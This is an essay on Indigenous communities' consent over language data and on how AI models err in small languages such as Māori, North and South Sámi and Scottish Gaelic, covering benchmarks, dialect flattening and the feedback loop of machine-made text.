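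Robertson writes that the Centre's policy is to ask any non-Aboriginal person or company to apply before using palawa kani. The Centre accepts its use for plants, animals and geographical features, but not for farms or office buildings with no connection to Aboriginal values. Reynolds based this authority on the UN Declaration, and admitted that nobody could enforce the Declaration until countries put it into their own law.

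Palawa kani is about as strong a case as anyone could make for owning a language, because an identifiable organisation has managed its reconstruction within living memory and still looks after it. Even so, the Centre's request failed, and by claiming the whole language the Centre had given the Foundation an easy reason to refuse. A narrower request might have done better, because the article included sample text that copyright could cover. The two sides also disagreed about whether the article would do any good. A lawyer for the Foundation wrote that it would strengthen and spread the language, and Reynolds was angry that the Foundation would not accept a worldview in which this was not a benefit.

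Wikimedia's Australian chapter has since moved somewhat closer to the Centre's position. Wikimedia Australia's *Respecting First Nations knowledge on Wikimedia platforms* (2026) introduces a guide under which contributors should consider who has the cultural authority to tell a story and whether the community agreed beforehand. The guide applies to the chapter's board, staff and funded projects, but is only a recommendation for volunteer editors. The Centre's dictionary remains closed to the general public, intentionally so according to *our language*, a page from wukalina Walk, a guided walk in Tasmania. Many language models learn from Wikipedia, so a developer could comply with every licence and still train a model on an account of palawa kani that the Centre considers mostly wrong.

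### Consent without ownership

The usual objection in both disputes was that nobody owns a language. The linguist Mark Liberman, whom Simpson quoted, warned that if property law covered languages, many supporters of the idea would dislike the results, and that Disney, for example, might end up owning one. He also asked whether elders could refuse permission to someone who wanted to criticise them. PARADISEC's *Power, open access and language rights* raises a related danger, that once people treat a language as property, others can steal it.

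Simpson thought the law could deal with the Disney problem. Australia's Aboriginal Land Rights Act of 1976 created trusts that hold land for a whole group and cannot sell it, and a similar trust could hold rights in a language. As for critics, people in the Aboriginal societies Simpson knew had an unquestioned right to speak their parents' languages, so only outsiders would need permission. But Simpson expected huge costs and profits for lawyers, and concluded that politeness, and teaching outsiders what is polite, would probably work better.

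Politeness may work on a visiting linguist, but it has not had much effect on companies that scrape the web. A middle position is that a group can have a say over a language it does not own, just as a town council can refuse permission for a quarry without owning the hill. This is easier to defend than a claim to copyright in every word. Theresa Sainty, a Tasmanian Aboriginal language worker, described the Centre's role in similar terms in Whose Knowledge?'s *Theresa Sainty and the path to revive the palawa kani language* (2023), saying it "has responsibility for reviving the language".

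The same distinction helps to make sense of statements by Taiuru that seem to conflict. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, a blog post about the Lionbridge dispute, Taiuru wrote that voice recognition and automated translation of Māori are colonisation, whether Māori or non-Māori people build them. But Taiuru ends the post by arguing that no one can colonise the language, and that no person, tribe or even Māori as a whole owns it.

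The 2025 version is more consistent. Taiuru still held that the language "can't be stolen or colonised", but also set out a policy requiring anyone who trains generative AI on Māori knowledge, including material in te reo Māori, to first get permission from the knowledge holder or author. The policy excludes sacred material, such as genealogies, entirely. On this view, the language is open to everyone, but developers must ask the keepers of particular stories and recordings before using them. A keeper may well be one person or family, so this is narrower than requiring consent from all Māori.

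The objection about ownership therefore defeats a community's claim to the language itself, but the community can still claim a say over what companies build from its recordings. Liberman's worry about critics is still partly justified, because a body that could stop people from writing what they liked in a language would be dangerous whatever its title. Article 46 of the Declaration also requires the exercise of Indigenous rights to respect everyone's fundamental freedoms.

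### When the community disagrees

A developer who accepts all this still has to find someone to ask for consent. In *Indigenous rights in, over or to research?*, Trosterud, Wiechetek and Kappfjell (2025) ask who has authority over an Indigenous people's language when its members disagree. They work at a Norwegian university, in a half-Indigenous group that builds technology for the Sámi languages of northern Europe. They report that Indigenous people disagree about whether to share all, some or none of their language data, and about whether AI will rescue the community, destroy it or make no difference. Some consider the language a lost cause.

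Trosterud and colleagues think researchers should explain the consequences of a choice and leave the choice to the people concerned. Their example is a South Sámi language nest, a preschool run in the language. It should admit children from Lule Sámi and North Sámi families if the aim is to give all the children company and all the teachers jobs, but not if the aim is to revive South Sámi.

That is sensible, but it does not identify the people concerned. Under Articles 18 and 33 of the Declaration, Indigenous peoples choose their own representatives and institutions by their own procedures. A company that sought out the body most likely to agree would be ignoring those procedures. The articles are less help where a people has two rival bodies, or none. A respected body can also have interests of its own. Taiuru praised Te Hiku's work for the language but pointed out that it had a conflict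 of interest in criticising Lionbridge, because both wanted to digitise te reo Māori.

Disagreement within a community is a poor reason to give up on collective consent. Members of towns and parliaments disagree too, and nobody concludes that an outside company should decide for them. But because members disagree, individual consent should be kept as well. If a nation's council approves a synthetic voice, a member who recorded stories for her grandchildren can still refuse to let the developer use them. The council can also refuse, but it should not be able to consent on her behalf.

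Some refusals will look odd to outsiders. The people of Jemez Pueblo in New Mexico do not want anyone to write down their language, Towa. A right to refuse would mean little if it covered only the refusals that developers found reasonable. Simpson told PARADISEC readers that this kind of refusal is rare. In Australia, according to Simpson, speakers usually welcome outsiders who want to learn their language if children still speak it, but when a language has nearly gone, descendants may resent these outsiders, especially if they seem to be making money from it. Developers should therefore expect the most resistance from the communities with the fewest speakers left.

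### Speakers who want the tools

A refusal can also deny something to members who would have said yes. If a young woman wants her phone to transcribe her grandmother's stories, and her council turns away the only company willing to build a speech recogniser, the council has decided for her too. It could limit its veto to outsiders and leave members free to build what they like, just as Simpson's elders did not license children to speak. But few people can build a speech recogniser on their own, so this freedom may not help her much. A refusal that lasts only until some condition is met does less damage. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre's restriction is formally of this kind, although the public is still waiting for the dictionary.

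In the long run, staying out of language technology might speed a language's decline, if young people come to do everything on their phones in the majority language. Trosterud and colleagues consider the shortage of data, and of people to create it, a central problem for Indigenous language technology. They publish their own data openly unless copyright or privacy prevents it. They think big technology companies have already taken the texts, so communities should concentrate on preventing harm from AI and using any benefits it brings.

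Speakers of Inari Sámi, a very small language of northern Finland that some of the group speak, might choose to give the models good text, reasoning that a model will write their language anyway and had better learn it from good writers. This is a reasonable risk for a community that wants to take it. But companies' having taken the old texts is no reason to give them the new ones, which may be all a community has left to bargain with. Trosterud and colleagues themselves say that sharing is a bad idea when it damages the language community.

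In *Must NLP be Extractive?*, Steven Bird doubts that most small languages need this technology. He estimates that about 500 of the world's 7,000 languages have the standard spelling, schooling and official uses that language technology assumes. The other 6,500 are mainly spoken. Their speakers ask an elder when they want to know something, tell children stories instead of handing them books, and use a more widely spoken language with outsiders. Bird argues that developers should build translation and speech recognition for those wider languages. Collecting more data from the small ones takes from their communities and gives back text that many speakers do not read.

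Bird's alternative comes from his work in Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people in northern Australia. He walked the same route with eight residents in turn, and each explained the same 18 places to him in Kunwinjku, producing an hour and 40 minutes of recordings. A senior elder approved the route to make sure it avoided secret and sacred sites. The traditional custodians, the local land management board, the regional land council and the university's ethics committee approved the research. Bird then went through the terms with each guide, including payment and the right to stop at any time. He kept the recordings private, for use only in that community, because he saw no other way to be sure how people would use them. A developer can evidently ask both the group and the individual. But Bird had worked in the community for years and had an adoptive family in the region, and he accepts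 that the method does not scale.

Bird's argument answers the worry about decline well where people use a language mainly in conversation. It is less convincing for te reo Māori, which has broadcasters, a written literature and learners across the country, or for Haida, whose learners often have no elder to ask. But there is little evidence that chatbots get people to speak a language to one another. In the New Zealand projections, nearly all the gain in fluent speakers came from community immersion. Refusing a chatbot for a few years is therefore probably less risky for a community than closing its preschool.

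### Three nations and a chatbot

Much depends on how a community decides, as this invented case shows. Three nations share a language. Upriver has 200 adults, Lake has 500 and Coast has 300. A diaspora of another 1,000 adults lives in distant cities. Only 100 people are fluent, 60 of them in Upriver and the rest in Lake and Coast. A committee of elders from all three nations looks after the language's recordings. A company offers to build a chatbot for learners and wants to train it on Lake's school readers, radio interviews from all three nations and a set of funeral songs.

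The diaspora favours the plan by 800 to 200, because its members have nobody to practise with. Lake favours it by 350 to 150 and Coast by 160 to 140, while Upriver opposes it by 150 to 50. The elders are divided on the chatbot but agree that nobody should use the songs.

Under majority rule the plan passes by 1,360 votes to 640. It also passes without the diaspora, by 560 to 440. But it fails if only fluent speakers vote and they oppose it by 68 to 32. The result therefore depends largely on who can vote. A single yes-or-no ballot would approve the songs along with everything else.

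If the three nations decide by consensus, nothing happens until Upriver agrees. This protects the nation with the most fluent speakers and gives the company a reason to offer something smaller, such as a tool for searching the interviews. But it also lets a nation with a tenth of the adults hold up the other two, and the fluent speakers are getting older while the talks go on.

A veto over sacred material would let the elders remove the songs and bar the chatbot from composing prayers. They need the power to bar prayers because even a model trained only on school readers could produce a prayer of some kind. Decisions about other material would need another rule, such as a majority vote.

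| Proposal | Majority of all adults, one ballot | Consensus of the three nations | Elders' veto on sacred material, majority vote on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on school readers and interviews | Yes | Not until Upriver agrees | Yes |
| Train on funeral songs | Yes | No | No |
| Release a chatbot for learners | Yes | Not until Upriver agrees | Yes |
| Let the chatbot compose prayers | Yes, unless the ballot excludes it | No | No |

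The sacred veto gives the most people what they want, but it depends on who decides what is sacred. A reader of Simpson's post recalled a professor in the United States who received death threats for teaching Arabic. The people who made the threats believed that the whole language was sacred and that only Muslims should teach it. A committee that could declare a whole language sacred could veto everything. The three nations would do better to agree on a list of protected material, with a way to add to it and to appeal, before any company approaches them.

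Upriver would still lose under this arrangement, and it should have more say than a vote gives it. It could reasonably withhold its own interviews, and its members could refuse to let their voices be used. Its case for stopping Lake from using Lake's own school readers is weaker, since the language belongs to Lake's children as much as to Upriver's elders. If Upriver withheld its material, the chatbot would learn little of the speech of the nation with the most fluent speakers, and the company should have to tell learners so.

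## What models get wrong when they write and speak in a small language

Before a community agrees to a chatbot for its learners, it needs some idea of what the chatbot will get wrong. Some mistakes come from the way software splits words, and developers can fix those. Others come from the texts a model learned from, and a bigger model may repeat those mistakes more fluently.

### Invented words

North Sámi has about 20,000 speakers in Norway, Sweden and Finland. In *Exploring Limitations and Risks of LLM-Based Grammatical Error Correction for Indigenous Languages*, Pirinen and Wiechetek (2025) tested how well ChatGPT could correct text in the language by giving it 101 sentences, some with mistakes and some without. They gave the same sentences to GramDivvun, a grammar checker that uses rules linguists wrote by hand.

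One writer had written the phrase *dáinna lágiin*, "in this way", as a single word. GramDivvun split it back into two, but ChatGPT replaced it with *dáidnalaččat*, which does not exist. Language models build many words from smaller pieces. Their training data includes so much English that they nearly always combine the pieces of common English words correctly. With little North Sámi to learn from, a model can join a plausible beginning to a plausible ending and produce a word that no speaker uses. GramDivvun relies on a word list, so it instead makes mistakes with real words missing from that list, as when it changed the name Hijiri to "Hiiri".

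Overall, 17% of ChatGPT's corrections were right, against 58% of GramDivvun's. ChatGPT fixed 13% of the real errors and GramDivvun fixed 60%. The scoring was strict, since a correction counted only if it changed exactly the right words in exactly the right way. But some of ChatGPT's changes were worse than a missed error. In a sentence about consultants dealing with manuscripts, it changed *mánusiid* (manuscripts) to *mánáid* (children). A spellchecker would not catch this, because both are real words. ChatGPT also explained its corrections, and one explanation gave *heivehit* as the correction for *heivehit*, the same word.

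Pirinen and Wiechetek belong to the group that develops GramDivvun, and they tested one version of ChatGPT with instructions in English. They left open whether the result would soon change. They also asked how the one available North Sámi computational linguist should spend the working day, and thought writing grammar rules still did more good than giving feedback to a chatbot.

### Foreign patterns under native words

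A sentence can contain only real words and still follow the grammar of another language. In *The Ethical Question*, Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues (2024) used Neurotõlge, a translation system from the University of Tartu, to translate a Guardian article into South Sámi, which has about 500 speakers. The system put *aktem*, the number "one", in front of a noun where English has "a", although South Sámi does not use the number this way. It translated the idiom "traces its roots" with words that mean roots are dragging.

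The translation also reversed the point of the story. The protesters wanted the government to demolish two wind farms that, according to the article, the government itself had called a human rights violation. In the South Sámi version, the government seems to be accusing somebody else. A bilingual reader could check the English, but anyone who relied on the translation would think the government was on the protesters' side.

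Models learn some of these mistakes from text written by people. The idiomatic way to say "I have red trousers" in South Sámi is *Mov leah rööpses måvhkah*, roughly "mine are red trousers". Many writers now use *Manne åtnam rööpses måvhkah*, "I own red trousers", which copies how Norwegian and Swedish express possession. Most of the writers in the main digital collection of South Sámi learned the language at school, in a few hours a week, and much official text is translated. A model trained on this collection would learn the Scandinavian pattern as normal South Sámi because the pattern is common in the collection.

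Developers usually deal with bad text by collecting more text, assuming that good sentences will outnumber bad ones. Wiechetek and colleagues doubt that this works for Sámi. The South Sámi corpus has about 2 million words, compared with 20 billion for Norwegian. The smallest corpus they knew of that had been used to build a usable large language model was Icelandic, with 2.7 billion words. A 2014 survey found spelling errors in 9% of South Sámi words and 0.65% of Icelandic words. In 20-word sentences, that is about two errors per sentence in South Sámi and one error every eight sentences in Icelandic.

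In a separate count in the same paper, only 13.4% of South Sámi sentences contained non-existent words. That is hard to reconcile with two errors per sentence, so the true rate is uncertain, but both counts are well above the rate for large languages. Some of the errors also reflect how new the spelling standard is. Norway and Sweden adopted a common spelling in 1978, but writers in Sweden may still type *ä* where the standard has *æ*, and writers in Norway may type *ø* where it has *ö*.

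Collecting more text from the web could make the models worse. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, but only seven of 45 Wikipedia editions in Indigenous languages around the Arctic had native speakers among their authors. Wiechetek and colleagues conclude that people who know the language well have to select and correct the training texts, then check the model's output.

### Lost macrons

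In written Māori, a macron marks a long vowel and can change the meaning of a word. For example, *tangata* means "person", and its plural is *tāngata*. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a report from the University of Waikato, describes how researchers fine-tuned T5, an older Google model, to translate from English into Māori. Given "Hine and Moana, these kits are yours", the model produced *Ko Hine, ko Moana, ko nei kti koutou tngata*. The last word should have been *tāngata*, and two other words had also lost letters.

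The fault lay in the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into pieces before the model processes it. T5's tokenizer has a fixed list of pieces, which its developers drew up from text without Māori. It replaces any character not on the list with an "unknown" marker, which disappears when the software turns the pieces back into text. Fine-tuning on perfect Māori would not have helped, because the model could not write *ā*.

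Changing the tokenizer solves this. The researchers repeated the test with mT5, whose developers had included Māori among its 101 languages. It wrote macrons normally, and after some training it could convert doubled vowels, another way of marking length, into vowels with macrons, turning *Kaati, ko teenaa hui teenaa!* into *Kāti, ko tēnā hui tēnā!* Restoring macrons to text that had lost them was harder, but mT5 did reasonably well. Many newer tokenizers can build any character from smaller computer codes, so the leading models rarely lose letters this way. But such a tokenizer doesn't ensure that the text makes sense. In the Waikato tests, GPT-2, an English model from 2019 that has one, produced macrons in meaningless strings of Māori words.

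### Flattened dialects

One of the North Sámi sentences began "Who would have thought" and used the verb form *livčče*. Some speakers use that form in their dialect, but the written standard requires *livččii* after a singular subject. ChatGPT and GramDivvun both correctly changed it to the standard form. Someone writing to the council might welcome that correction, but in a transcript of an elder's story it would remove part of how she spoke.

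Pirinen and Wiechetek suggest that ChatGPT got this one right because *livččii* is the more common form. Models generally flatten dialects for the same reason, since they tend to produce frequent forms and most written text is in the standard. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, uses the term "prestige drift" for the gradual replacement of dialect features by their high-status equivalents as people pass text through a model repeatedly. Any single change may be too small to notice. The paper mainly discusses Arabic and reports no experiments, so it explains how the drift would happen but doesn't show how fast.

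ChatGPT writes Māori in the standardised form that schools teach and national television broadcasts, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at Waikato, told Te Ao Māori News in *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026) that he wants tools that can speak different dialects, because "a general, common Māori language" lacks some of the language's richness. His student Kingsley Eng has built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, which the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) calls the first of its kind. So developers can preserve a dialect's distinct features if they have recordings of it and choose to keep them separate from the rest.

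### Fluent sentences with foreign content

In Scottish Gaelic, grass is *gorm*, which usually translates as "blue". *GaelEval* (Devine, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of usage that a word-for-word translation would miss. A model that called grass *uaine*, "green", would make no grammatical mistake, but it would be following English usage rather than Gaelic.

Wiechetek and colleagues asked ChatGPT where the South Sámi area is. It named some regions of Norway and Sweden and added a line about unique culture and traditions. The researchers then wrote the answer they would have liked, which described 16 reindeer-herding communities, three dialect areas, the family ties behind both, and the harm done by Norwegian and Swedish policies. They had asked in English, so an answer for tourists was reasonable enough. But they worry that a model asked in South Sámi would give people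 who live there a translation of the same answer.

Weaker models can produce plain nonsense in readable language. The Waikato team fine-tuned Meta's downloadable Llama 2 model and asked it about the Treaty of Waitangi. It produced a readable Māori sentence stating that the governments of India and Asia had made the treaty in 1840. Only the date is right. A learner who did not know the history could pick up useful vocabulary from the sentence while also believing its false claim about who made the treaty.

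### The Waikato tests and "ChatGPT reo"

The Waikato researchers wanted to know whether Māori could run their own models instead of sending text to companies overseas. They therefore worked on the university's Hamilton campus, mostly with models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. They first fine-tuned these models on whatever Māori text they could get, including theses, Wikipedia articles and a large set of English questions and answers translated with Google Translate. A native speaker had told them that such translations tended to be poor.

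The models' answers were also poor. When asked what good school does, the fine-tuned Llama 2 began a sentence and then repeated the word *momo* ("kind") until it ran out of space. InternLM2, a Chinese model, was asked in Māori for a prayer to open a meeting and translated the request into English instead. Falcon, which the team had not trained on any Māori, was asked for a poem in Māori and wrote one in English.

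The team then stopped retraining the models and gave them source material instead. For each question, software searched a Māori document for similar passages and added them to the prompt, with an instruction to answer only from those passages and only in Māori. This helped some models. Mistral NeMo gave reasonable answers about an article on Māori education. Llama 3.1, asked about the same article, gave the purpose of a *korowai*, a cloak worn for warmth and as a sign of prestige, as *he tiakareti*, "a chocolate". The search software may be partly responsible, because it used a vocabulary that did not seem to include Māori and could have retrieved the wrong passages.

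These tests are weak evidence about the best commercial models. ChatGPT's Māori was already "scarily good" in June 2023, as Keegan told RNZ in *How will ChatGPT impact te reo Māori?* (2023). The tests do show that Māori could choose at the time between foreign companies' models, which wrote good Māori, and models they could run on their own affordable machines, which wrote it badly.

Keegan feared that even good Māori from a chatbot could shift the language towards a ChatGPT version of itself, according to CathNews' *Te reo Māori threatened by AI* (2023). The Waikato report uses the phrase "ChatGPT reo" (*reo* means "language") for output that is well formed but culturally inauthentic. Such output is a real possibility, but the report gives no examples of it and no test for recognising it.

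The closest thing to a test in the report is a detector, a small model that the researchers trained to tell Māori written by people from Māori produced by Google Translate. It was right about 98% of the time. This may not mean that machine-made Māori has a recognisable style, because the detector tended to label any short sentence as machine-made, and the two sets of text also differed in subject. The report's example of human writing is a ceremonial greeting to the landing places of the North Island, and its example of machine translation is an instruction to write an algorithm. The detector could therefore have scored well partly by learning to tell the subjects apart.

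Detection may also be harder in languages with less text. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier recognised all the German translations by Google's Gemini but only 83% of its Pashto ones. Pashto has tens of millions of speakers, far more than Māori, so a school screening Māori worksheets for machine translation should not count on 98%, least of all for short exercises or text from a newer model.

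### How to count errors in speech

Researchers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate. In the formula, substitutions are wrong words, deletions are missing words and insertions are extra words:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

The Waikato team tested two sizes of OpenAI's Whisper on a recording of the four-word phrase *ngā tama a Rangi*, "the sons of Rangi". Rangi is the sky father in Māori tradition. The report does not give error rates, but readers can calculate them from the transcripts, ignoring capitals and full stops.

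| Version of Whisper | Transcript | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ngātama ārangi | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4/4 = 100% |
| Large | Ngā tama ārangi | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/4 = 50% |

The large version got *ngā* and *tama* right, left out *a* and wrote *ārangi* for *Rangi*. The small version got no complete word right. Apart from the spaces and one macron, every letter in both transcripts is correct, and a Māori speaker could read either aloud and be understood. A transcript with a word error rate of 100% can therefore still be useful. The rate can also exceed 100% if a transcript has enough extra words.

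The measure also depends on decisions about spelling. Massively Multilingual Speech, Meta's system trained on Bible readings, transcribed a short clip for the Waikato team as *kotahi ano te tupuna o te tangata maori*. *Ano* and *maori* are both errors if macrons count, but not if the tester removes macrons before comparing, as some do. The measure also weights every error equally, so a misspelt "the" counts as much as the wrong ancestor's name.

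### FLEURS, Te Taumata and who decides what is correct

Somebody also has to write the "correct" transcript that a word error rate is measured against. For FLEURS, the public test set that OpenAI used to evaluate Whisper, professional translators translated English sentences from Wikipedia into 101 languages, and volunteers or paid readers recorded the translations. Duncan and colleagues, at Te Hiku Media, marked the Māori part as they would a student's work.

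They found beginners' grammar, misplaced macrons and English sentence patterns. The translator had described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, which refers to physical or emotional weight, when Māori has other words for congestion. The sentences mention Māori people only four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand about 800 years ago.

Some of the readers also misread their sentences. One was supposed to say *I ētahi wā ka tino hiahia te kaiako kia haere ōna ākonga ki tōna taha*, but said *E ētahi wā kia tino haehae kē kaiako ki haere ōna ākonga ki tōna taha*. Five of the 15 words are different, so a recogniser that transcribed the reader exactly would have a word error rate of 33%, while one that guessed the intended sentence would get a perfect score.

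Te Hiku built its own test set, Te Taumata, mainly from interviews, conversations and community meetings.

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |

One language expert transcribed each recording, a senior expert reviewed it, and the two discussed anything they could not make out. Te Taumata is also closer to ordinary talk, with people speaking over one another, one-word replies such as *āe* ("yes"), switches between Māori and English, and some New Zealand English. The most important part, Native Sound, contains recordings of the four speakers born before 1930, most of whom learned Māori in homes with little English.

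The error rate of Te Hiku's recogniser fell from 27% to 10% on Te Taumata. As the recogniser got better at Native Sound, it got steadily worse on FLEURS, so anyone who had only the FLEURS scores would have told Te Hiku to stop.

Duncan and colleagues suggest that this happened because FLEURS contains no speech like that of the old native speakers, and they take it as further evidence that FLEURS is unfit for their purpose. That is plausible, given how many mistakes FLEURS contains. But a recogniser that learned more and more from one archive could also have become worse at other kinds of Māori, even good Māori. There is some sign of this within Te Taumata, where results improved on Native Sound but got slightly worse for younger first-language speakers and for bilingual speech. The test set's makers also acknowledge that it leans towards the dialect of the far north. They keep it private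 to protect the community's control over it, so outsiders cannot check the scores.

Te Hiku accepted the losses because its community prioritized the native sound and wanted learners to hear and aim for the Māori of their great-grandparents. A broadcaster that needed subtitles for presenters in their twenties could reasonably have made the opposite choice. Both would be choosing what counts as good Māori. The people who made FLEURS also made that choice, though they may not have thought of it that way. Te Hiku had a better claim to choose for its own region, since its elders had asked it to build the tools and its staff knew the speakers and their families.

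The problem affects languages other than Māori. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examines tests for Icelandic. The makers of one test produced "incorrect" sentences automatically, by deleting a word or swapping two adjacent words, without involving native speakers. Some of the supposedly correct sentences contained errors. Icelandic has linguists who can find and publish such faults, but many endangered languages do not.

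### Why Waikato liked Whisper and Te Hiku did not

The Waikato report says the large version of Whisper worked so well in Māori that the team saw no need to fine-tune it. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, was much more critical of the big companies' tools. On the New Zealand news site Scoop in 2024, he said it was clear that no proficient speakers had worked on them, because proficient speakers "wouldn't release tools with such bad pronunciation".

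The two sides are partly discussing different things. Pronunciation is an issue for software that speaks, but Whisper only converts speech to text. The Waikato team judged transcripts of mostly easy material, namely short, clear recordings of traditional narrative and a television programme about kōhanga reo, the Māori-language preschools. They assessed these transcripts by eye and didn't report word error rates. They also compared Whisper with Meta's system, which produced a short, partly garbled transcript of the same programme, so Whisper looked good by comparison.

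Even the good transcripts have mistakes. The report says Whisper handled the programme's occasional English well, but one of the English lines it quotes from the transcripts is "We've got nine jaws, really?", which is probably a transcription error.

Te Hiku needed to transcribe elders, some of them born more than a century ago, who spoke slowly and paused in the middle of a thought. It tested each new version of its recogniser against Whisper on those voices. It also cared about how OpenAI had obtained the recordings used to train Whisper, and would have refused to deploy Whisper however well it performed. Waikato and Te Hiku can both be right about the software, because a student who wants rough subtitles for a television programme has different needs from an archivist.

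### How the 2026 models do

In April 2026, Devine and colleagues published results for 19 models in Scottish Gaelic. ChatGPT writes all the Celtic languages, but OpenAI's list of supported languages for ChatGPT includes none of them. Gaelic speakers therefore never received an announcement they could respond to or a request for consent.

A Gaelic expert wrote 120 multiple-choice, fill-in-the-gap questions, focused on points of grammar where a literal translation from English would fail. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 83.3% right, while thirty fluent speakers averaged 78.1%. GPT-5 scored 69.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.2%, and the best models with downloadable weights scored 45%. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-5.2 scored only 43.3%, though it is newer than GPT-5.

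Gemini's result is impressive, but the test probably favours the formal grammar that people learn from books, which is also what a model learns best. In a small sample, twelve native speakers who had learned Gaelic before the age of five averaged 70.9%, while seven advanced speakers, most of whom had learned it as adults, averaged 82.6%. The learners are unlikely to speak better Gaelic than the native speakers, who may have used forms that their families use.

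Fluent speakers still did much better than the models on everyday conversation. They got 85% of the items on questions and question tags (such as "isn't it?" at the end of a sentence) right, compared with 50% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for GPT-5. On set phrases, they got 82%, while the leading models got between 40% and 60%. Each of these categories had only ten items, so the exact figures could easily change. But a learner with nobody to practise with wants a chatbot for exactly this kind of conversation.

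A multiple-choice test also cannot show whether a model invents words, because the test supplies the answers. Devine and colleagues had the models translate podcast transcripts as well, and scored the results from 0 to 100 by their overlap with professional translations. Most models scored lower translating into Gaelic than out of it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70 into English and 53 into Gaelic. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 71 in both directions, so the old gap between reading a small language and writing it has nearly closed for at least one model.

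The two Gemini 3 models got over 90% of questions about Gaelic culture right, although GPT-5.2 had written the questions and probably made them too easy. Across all the models, scores were nearly ten points lower when the questions were in Gaelic rather than English, so a Gaelic speaker could get worse answers about Gaelic culture by asking in Gaelic.

Results for Irish are similar. In *Irish-BLiMP* (2025), GPT-5 chose the grammatical sentence 73.5% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, while models with downloadable weights scored close to chance. Downloadable models have since improved. Údarás na Gaeltachta, the state agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking regions, runs a public ranking of models. Its *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, entered the top five and overtook several commercial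 models. Gemini 3 Flash stayed in first place, ahead of the larger Gemini 3 Pro. The agency concludes that the gains in English from making a model larger do not necessarily carry over to Irish.

Many researchers save speakers' time by having one model grade another's writing, but this works badly in small languages. In *Qomhrá* (2025), Irish speakers preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro among several leading models, but the model graders disagreed. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) found the same problem in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Three native speakers and several model graders scored 100 texts from six small models on a scale of 1 to 5. The speakers' average scores for the six models ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while the model graders' ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89. For correct language, the model graders rated an old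 GPT-2 slightly above a newer Russian model, but the speakers rated it far below. A developer who reports good results in an endangered language should therefore say whether any speakers read the output.

In the languages that people have tested, the leading models mostly no longer make the crudest of the older errors. Telkom University reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity now answer fluently in Māori, without dropping letters or lapsing into English. The models tested in Gaelic were still weak in idiom, though later models may have improved. It is harder to tell whether models have become any better at dialects, because the tests mostly cover the standard form of a language.

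Māori, Irish and Scottish Gaelic have schools, broadcasters and a fair amount of text online. South Sámi has 2 million words of text, many of them misspelt, and Haida has fewer than ten fluent speakers. Good results in Irish are weak evidence that a model will do well in either language. A community in that position should ask its own speakers to try a model on the stories, dialects and everyday phrases they care about before letting learners use it.

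## How machine-made text reaches learners and later models

Machine-made text is text that a model has written or translated, whether or not a person has checked it. It can reach pupils even if their school has tested a chatbot and rejected it. They may read it in an encyclopedia article or in a phrasebook that a parent ordered online, with no label showing where it came from. Once somebody publishes the text, developers can also collect it and train the next model on it, including its mistakes.

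### One article's way round the loop

Take an invented case. An enthusiast in Ohio who speaks no Greenlandic notices that the Greenlandic Wikipedia has no article about volcanoes.

1. The enthusiast pastes the English article into a translation program. The result looks like Greenlandic but contains made-up words and English sentence patterns.
2. The enthusiast publishes the result. On the English Wikipedia somebody would soon notice an unreadable article, but a small edition may have nobody to notice.
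3. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, saves the article. It stores the page as Greenlandic, however bad the Greenlandic is.
4. A developer who needs Greenlandic text trains a model on the page, and the made-up words become part of the model's Greenlandic.
5. Someone uses the new model to write an article about earthquakes.

Wikipedia has more influence on this process than its size suggests because developers also use it to choose their other training text, as Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*. CCNet, a program that sorts a huge public copy of the web by language, identifies languages with a classifier trained on Wikipedia. Other developers use Wikipedia as their standard of good writing and keep the web pages that most resemble it. If most of a language's Wikipedia edition is bad translation, these methods could keep pages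 with the same faults and discard blogs by fluent speakers.

Learners can pass the mistakes on as well. A student who picks up a made-up word from an article may use it in an essay or a post, and a crawler may copy that text too. Because a person wrote the sentence, software that looks for machine-made text would probably miss it.

### Why the loop is tighter for a small language

Suppose people have published 10,000 sentences in a small language, and somebody adds 1,000 machine-made articles of 20 sentences each. Two thirds of the 30,000 sentences in the corpus are now machine-made. A trillion words of English, at 20 words to a sentence, is about 50 billion sentences. The same 20,000 machine-made sentences would be about one in 2.5 million of those, and it would take 100 billion to make up two thirds of the English corpus.

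Machine-made text can affect a single point of grammar more than its overall share of text suggests. In South Sámi, for example, possession can be expressed with the idiomatic pattern "mine are red trousers" or the copied pattern "I own red trousers". Suppose one sentence in 100 is about owning something, people use the idiomatic pattern 70% of the time, and the model always uses the copied one.

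| | Sentences about owning | Idiomatic pattern | Copied pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Machine-made | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Whole corpus | 300 | 70 (23%) | 230 (77%) |

A model trained only on the sentences people wrote would mostly write the idiomatic pattern, while one trained on the whole corpus would mostly write the copied pattern without making any new mistake. The people who wrote the first 10,000 sentences have not changed how they write, but their sentences are now a minority of the corpus.

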